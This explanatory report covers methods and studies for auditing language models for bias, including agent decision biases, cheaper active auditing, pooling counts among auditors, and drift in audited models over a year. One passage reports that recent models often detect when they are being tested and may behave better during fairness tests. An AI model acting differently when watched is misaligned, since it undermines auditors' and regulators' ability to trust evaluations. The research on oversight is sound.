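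At a rate of 0.1%, few users would notice a problem, but a service that answers 100 million requests would produce 100,000 stereotyped answers. The figure depends on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, OpenAI had people rate a set of public conversations, and they agreed with GPT-4o more than 90% of the time on sex, but less often on race and ethnicity. GPT-4o also found fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about sex, but readers can't tell whether there were fewer or GPT-4o missed more of them.

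OpenAI published the instructions it used, so outsiders can run a similar experiment on public conversations. But without the private conversations, they can't repeat the main study, check how often each kind of request occurs, or read the answers that GPT-4o flagged or passed. The study was also limited to text, mostly in English, and to what a name reveals. Users give away much more about themselves, for instance by mentioning a pregnancy or writing in dialect.

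#### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI made the method a standard part of its testing. Its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both include a first-person fairness evaluation. Anthropic tests for other things. The bias section of one of its 2026 reports covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a fixed set of questions that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text doesn't contain the answer. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic counts bias and integrity among its standard safety evaluations.

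These tests let a developer compare one model with the next. They are much less useful to an employer, because none of them measures which applicants the model would select for an interview under that employer's own prompt.

### Everyday decisions that fixed tests leave out

Hiring gets a lot of attention from researchers and lawmakers, but hardly anyone audits the many small decisions AI agents make when they carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel. Alexander, Li and colleagues searched for bias across everyday life in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, published in November 2026.

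The researchers started from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey that classifies how people spend their days, instead of choosing sensitive topics themselves. They paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, which made 804 combinations. For each combination, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 invented characters from each group, each of whom chose an option. The researchers measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest shares choosing the same option.

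They ended up with 506 cases of statistically significant differences, spread over all 17 of the survey's categories. Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations:

- Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.
- Only 25% of very conservative characters filled in the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did.
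- Every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, one of several choices that favoured privacy.

In almost half of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, although each had a different background and personality. A test set about hiring or criminal justice would not have contained these situations. Each choice looks trivial, but the effects could add up. An agent that assumes its user prefers informal channels might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, leaving the user with fewer records to rely on in a dispute.

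The 506 cases don't show how common such bias is. If a situation produced no significant difference, the researchers had the model write another, up to three more times. With four attempts at the 5% level, an unbiased model would still show a significant difference by chance in up to 19% of combinations, or about 150 of the 804. Two other models, from Google and Alibaba, ranked the groups in the same order in more than 92% of the 306 cases the researchers reran, so most of the findings are probably not flukes of one model.

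However, the reruns used the same characters, whose personalities a language model had generated. The model may have made the non-binary characters more private from the start, in which case the bias would lie in how it portrays people rather than how it acts for them. Real agents are also seldom explicitly told the user's race or politics. They may infer these from other information, but the study didn't test that.

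#### Which cases the public would investigate

An auditor can't follow up on hundreds of cases at once, so Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which one in each pair deserved a review more. The participants made 8,010 choices in all.

People who judged the same pair of cases agreed only 52.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their combined choices still identified 36 cases as more important and 34 as less important, while random choices would have identified about 17 in total. The high-priority cases came from 16 of the 17 categories of activity, so an audit restricted to a few sensitive subjects would have missed many of them. People prioritized cases with high stakes and cases in which a whole group acted alike. A larger gap between groups made a case seem more urgent only when the groups were political.

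The public's judgement was also biased. Some participants dismissed a difference because it matched what they already believed about a group. One thought it fitting that female characters were more likely to set off an alarm when a stranger came to the door, while another objected that this made women look fearful. The name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306, even though all the non-binary characters had behaved identically. Crowds can point auditors towards problems they hadn't considered, but a low ranking doesn't mean a case is harmless.

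### Choosing the most informative queries

Every extra prompt, group or task multiplies the number of queries an auditor needs, and commercial developers charge for each query. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the cost by choosing each batch of queries based on earlier answers.

They measured how well a system ranks cases for each group. For software that detects hate speech, this measure, called AUC, is the probability that it gives a hateful comment a higher score than a harmless one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The auditor wants to know the gap between two groups:

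$$\Delta_{\text{AUC}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{group 0}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{group 1}}$$

The method works in rounds:

1. The auditor sends the system a small, balanced set of texts and records its scores.
2. The auditor trains two small models to reproduce those scores. One makes the gap between the groups as large as the scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow.
3. The true gap should lie between these two values. If they are close enough together, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.
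4. Otherwise, the auditor sends the system the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and repeats the process.

Suppose the gap could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.26 after the first round, so the system could be nearly fair or badly biased. Texts that both small models score the same way can't narrow this range, so the auditor skips them. If later answers put the gap between 0.12 and 0.16, the auditor can report it as 0.14, give or take 0.02.

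The researchers compared this with stratified sampling, in which the auditor draws texts at random from each group. The table shows the average number of queries each method needed.

| System | Permitted error | Stratified sampling | Active method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
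| GPT-4.1 mini, inferring occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is the best case, and it comes from a detector that the researchers had deliberately given a large bias. On GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the same precision. The model's actual gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an audit accurate to within 0.02 might not clearly distinguish it from zero.

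The method also assumes that the auditor has a large pool of texts, about 50,000 in each of these tests, each labelled with the right answer and the person's group. That is realistic for public comments that people have already labelled, but not for hiring, where nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The result still applies to only one task and one prompt, so lower query costs help mainly by letting an auditor repeat the test with more prompts.

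### Pooling results among auditors

An auditor may also lack suitable cases to test. Hospitals and employers have records of their own patients and applicants, but privacy law may stop them from sharing these. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., October 2026) proposes that each auditor share only how many people from each group it tested and how many received a positive decision.

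Results from a single auditor can be badly misleading. In one experiment, 20 simulated auditors each received part of a set of online comments and measured the gap in how often a language model flagged comments about two groups. The middle 90% of their estimates spanned 0.14 when the auditors held similar comments and 1.81 when their comments differed greatly, out of a possible 2. Many auditors were wrong about which group's comments the model flagged more often.

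Averaging the auditors' estimates doesn't solve this, but adding up their counts can. With every count totalled across all the auditors, the combined gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{positive decisions in group A}}{\text{people tested in group A}} - \frac{\text{positive decisions in group B}}{\text{people tested in group B}}$$

An invented example shows how different the two answers can be:

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap (A minus B) |
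|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 80 of 100 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | −10 points |
| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | −10 points |
| Counts added together | 81 of 110 (74%) | 29 of 110 (26%) | +47 points |

Both auditors find that group B does better, and the average of their results shows the same. But across everyone they tested, group A does far better, because most of its members applied where the model accepts most people. This combined figure is correct for the whole population if the auditors' cases represent it. If the two auditors had tested different jobs, though, each auditor's result would also be correct for its own job. The pooled pymetrics results had the same limitation, so shared counts should supplement the separate results.

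Sharing also lets a dishonest auditor protect the developer. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made an unfair model look fair by inventing counts. The usual defence is to discard unusual reports, but an honest auditor with unusual patients or applicants would also look suspicious.

Biswas and colleagues instead have all auditors report in rounds, with a fixed number of queries in each. They give less weight to an auditor whose new counts don't fit its earlier ones. An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same cases, so its counts stay fairly steady, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its counts to offset what the others report. With 23% of auditors dishonest, the error in the estimated gap stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 for other defences. Even with 49% dishonest, the method never classified a moderately or very unfair model as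 fair. Models close to the threshold for unfairness were harder to classify, since a small error can change the result.

These results depend on the favourable assumptions that someone approves the auditors beforehand and that dishonest auditors may work with the developer but not with each other. A developer that recruited several auditors could presumably coordinate them, and the simulations don't show how well the defence would work in that case.

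The researchers also assume that the developer's system can't distinguish an audit query from an ordinary one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models often detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a fairness test could behave better than usual, so finding no unfairness with invented résumés is weaker evidence than finding none in an employer's records of real decisions.

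## An audit repeated after a year: when the model behind the name changes

An audit describes a language model on the day of the test, but organisations may rely on the result for much longer. In New York City, for example, an audit of a hiring tool is valid for a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026 to see how well such results last. On the main test, every model favoured founders from elite universities every time. But by the second round, three of the four original models were no longer available in the way the study had used them, and the fourth model's pattern of preferences had changed.

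### One pitch and 216 founders

Each model played a venture capitalist, an investor who buys stakes in young companies. It received a short pitch for a language-learning tool with the founder's name and university, and answered whether it would invest and how many euros. The 36 names suggested women and men of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The founder had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

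Pairing every name with every university gives 36 × 6, or 216, profiles. Each model judged each profile 25 times, so a run took 5,400 calls. The three rounds took 248,400 calls. Most of these were made in October 2026, when six models each judged the original pitch and five others.

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's bias, so Facchini kept the prompt files from each round. The files from September 2025 and September 2026 are identical, character for character, so the wording can't explain any change in the answers.

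The models were harder to keep constant. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 on 31 May 2026, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash the next day. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, had already withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the shared service the study used. Only OpenAI still offered its model, GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, and OpenAI will shut it down on 14 January 2027.

### GPT-4.1 a year later

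Facchini measured each preference in standard deviations of the amount invested (Cohen's d), much as Upstart's monitor did for interest rates. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more on average, a d of 0.47. A year later the premium was €12,966 and d had fallen to 0.37, about four fifths of its earlier value. In the table, a positive number means more money for the first group named.

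| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, against other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women, against men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French names, against White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma names, against White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Kurdish names, against White American names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Han Chinese names, against White American names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
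| Latinx names, against White American names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| University in China, against the United States | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain, against the United States | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

In 2025 the model gave White American founders less than any other group. By 2026 most of those gaps had shrunk, and the premium for French names had disappeared. Together, the nine preferences changed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005).

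It is less certain which of them changed. Each run has 5,400 answers but only six names for each origin, and a model may favor one of those names in particular. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter test that treats the names, not the calls, as the independent units. No single change is significant on that test after correction for multiple tests. The declines in the elite and French premiums are both significant on the looser test, which counts every call separately.

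The October column helps separate real change from ordinary variation. The elite premium moved by 0.01 in the five weeks before October and by 0.10 in the year before that. The preference for women moved about as much in those five weeks as in the year before, so there is no good evidence of a real change in it.

In a further breakdown labeled exploratory, Facchini traces the smaller elite premium to the American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed.

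GPT-4.1 also funded every founder in both years. An auditor who compared only selection rates would have calculated an impact ratio of 1.00 for every group and missed these preferences.

### Successors with the same preference in other forms

Facchini compared each original model with the one its provider offered in its place in September 2026.

| Original and successor | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor | d, original | d, successor |
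|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411, Mistral Large 2512 | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The nine preferences taken together differ significantly in all four pairs, but for the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remains significant after correction across all the pairs. Mistral's premium fell in euros while its d more than doubled. This happened because d divides the premium by the standard deviation of the model's amounts, which dropped from about €106,000 to €39,000 in the new model.

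Elite founders' advantage under DeepSeek shifted mostly from the amount awarded to the chance of being funded. Among founders who received money, the elite premium fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share funded grew from 6.8 to 33.5 percentage points. The overall funding rates imply that the old model funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.89. The new model funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. If the four-fifths rule applied to education, the old model would pass and the new one would fail.

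Women received more than men in all 16 runs on the main pitch, with d ranging from 0.07 for the old Mistral model to 0.54 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Their advantage grew in three of the four pairs and shrank in the OpenAI pair.

The October round tested whether the elite premium depended on the business. Besides the language tool, the models judged pitches for delivery routing, bookkeeping, energy monitoring, physiotherapy and second-hand children's clothes. The premium was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But the size of the premium varied considerably, and for Mistral's model it was 2.7 times as large on one pitch as on another.

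### Version drift, product drift and evidence that expires

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audited model can change. Version drift is a change in what a model returns while its name still refers to the same model. For example, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. OpenAI warns that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model. Product drift occurs when a company replaces, redirects or retires the model behind a name or product.

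Gemini 3.7 Flash shows how fast product drift can happen. Google released it on 13 August 2026, and Facchini audited it on 14 September. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the audit result described the model behind the name for only 24 more days. Software that used the old name kept working. When Facchini tested the new model, the elite premium had risen from a d of 0.41 to 0.61, and the preference for women from 0.25 to 0.47.

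A widely cited example of drift is better evidence about successive versions of a model than about a fixed one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 without any version change. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the two figures came from explicitly different versions.

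Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring depends on where a bias lies and who controls changes to the model. Models trained on similar data may share a bias, so replacing one with another may not remove it. But the measurement applies only to the model the auditor tested. If the provider then changes that model, the bias may persist, but the old result is no longer valid evidence of it. Neither the organisation using the model nor the regulator can tell from the old result or the model's answers that this has happened.

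An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because it decides when to replace the model.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of five providers and Together AI. One person classified them with help from a language model.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice for a model in the study |
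|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet; Claude Fable 5.1 is still active |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons but gives no reason for using one for GPT-4.1. Its own list of retirements is more reassuring, since it shows that OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1.

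None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the provider will announce changes to it. The notice periods appear in documentation, which a provider can rewrite. A version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* with entries up to September 2024 promised six months' notice and at least a year of availability from launch. The current version promises 60 days' notice. It also lists tentative earliest retirement dates, about a year after each launch.

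Those dates would help an organisation that audits a model as soon as it comes out. They don't protect the organisation from version drift, because Anthropic's promise to keep a model fixed doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

### How much the study proves

The finding that models disappear is the most secure, because the providers' own records confirm it. The claims about bias need more caution.

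Elite education isn't a protected characteristic, and an investor might have sound economic reasons to value it. Facchini chose it because the effect was large and appeared in every model, which makes a change easier to detect. The persistence of this effect doesn't show that biases by race or sex persist in the same way. The preference for women did persist, but GPT-4.1's preference for French names didn't. The hiring test by Gao and colleagues suggests that a bias can reverse between generations of models.

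Facchini designed the first round to find out whether founders' characteristics affected investment decisions, and developed the theory only after seeing the results of the first two rounds. Those results can be consistent with the theory, but they are not an independent test of it. The October round is a better test on one point, because Facchini had predicted in writing, before collecting the data, that the elite premium would appear across pitches.

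The 2025 records also don't show which model answered. Billing records support the identity of three of the four models, but none survives for GPT-4.1, so the evidence for its identity is the code that made the requests. The change in answers might reflect version drift, or OpenAI might have served another model under the same name. Facchini claims only that requests using that name returned different answers.

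Most of the comparisons with successors can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a year's delay, because only OpenAI's pair was tested on the same day. The settings also differed. Facchini set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.7 where the provider allowed it. Google has since deprecated that setting and Anthropic has removed it, so later auditors can't always repeat an old test exactly.

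The normal variation in these models' results is also unknown. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same period, and had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. GPT-4.1's decline of 0.10 in a year is smaller than any of these changes, although GPT-4.1 itself looked steadier. Several runs close together at each date would have given a baseline for normal variation.

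### A cheap alarm for silent changes

Chauvin and colleagues developed a way to detect changes that providers don't announce. Their software sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one token, meaning a word or part of a word. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of several possible tokens. The software averages these over 24 requests and compares them with the averages from the next 24:

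$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i \right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ before and after, and $n$ is the number of tokens. If one token moves from −0.5 to −1.7 and another from −1.2 to −2.8, the differences are 1.2 and 1.6, and $S$ is 1.4. The researchers flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and far outside that service's usual range.

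Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices used in the study, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. Over more than four months in 2025, the monitoring found 37 suspected changes among 189 services, none of them on the 19 services that OpenAI ran. This is some evidence against frequent version drift at OpenAI, but the monitoring overlapped with only the first few months of Facchini's year, and small shifts do not trigger the alarm.

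The method works only where a provider returns log probabilities, which 23% of the services available through one large gateway did. It also can't show what changed or whether the change affected fairness. Auditors can best use it to decide when to run the fairness tests again.

### What the remedies would cost, and who could impose them

#### Audits of model classes

Facchini suggests testing a bias across a provider's successive models, so that the finding outlasts any one of them. Most of the expense would be the auditor's time. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, one run of 5,400 short prompts would cost roughly $5, though long résumés or models that reason before answering would cost more.

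An employer can learn from a class audit which biases to look for in a new model, but not how large they will be, and a bias may run in the opposite direction from the one the audit found. Employers have little reason to pay for tests of models they don't use, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to commission those tests.

Providers' contract terms could hinder a repeat audit. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that six of nine providers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be read as prohibiting it. They propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Legislators would have to create it, though a provider could change its own terms at any time.

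#### A version record in every response

Facchini's second remedy is for every response to identify the model requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets outsiders confirm that they are using the model covered by its published safety evaluation. But the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an auditor can later check that the version has not changed.

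Recording only the model's name isn't enough, since Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium grew between September and October while its reported name stayed the same. The record would also have to cover the host, safety filters, hidden instructions and default settings. Microsoft's Azure, for instance, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't.

Labelling versions should be fairly cheap, but keeping old ones available is not. Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after it shuts a model down, in which case the customer pays. Only providers can supply the record, so legislators would have to require it or large customers demand it in their contracts. Facchini reads the EU's AI Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model inside another company's high-risk system.

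#### Re-audits triggered by changes

The third remedy is to repeat the audit when the model changes instead of once a year. Some triggers are easy to automate. For example, OpenAI publishes model shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so an employer could schedule a new audit as soon as a date appears. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that the employer's system then block the new model until it passes set tests. This works if the old model stays available during testing, but it would not have worked for a company using Gemini 3.7 Flash, because Google made the switch itself.

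Repeating every test after every change would be wasteful. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends a register that lists what each piece of evidence depends on, when it expires and which changes call it into question. Depending on the change, someone might just record it, review the old result or run the test again. Abraham and Bucknall likewise match the response to the change:

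- A large shift in a model's abilities or in what it refuses to do would require a full re-evaluation.
- Measurable drift on a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation.
- A change to a component such as a filter or hidden instructions would require a public log entry.

A model's treatment of women could change without any large shift in its abilities, so the fixed prompts would have to include fairness tests. Providers might also tune their models to prompts they know, which is a reason to change the prompts regularly or keep some secret.

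Scheduled audits are still needed even when certain changes trigger a new one, because version drift may go unnoticed. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for new assessments at planned intervals and after important changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends continuous automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. It also recommends certificates that state which model and settings they cover and what would require a new evaluation.

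Employers could adopt these routines themselves, and a regulator could require them without power over the providers. New York could, for example, make an audit lapse when the model behind a hiring tool changes. But an employer usually rents the tool from a vendor, which may rent the model from a provider. The provider would then have to tell the vendor about a change, and the vendor would have to tell the employer. None of the standard contracts Facchini examined requires the provider to announce a change.
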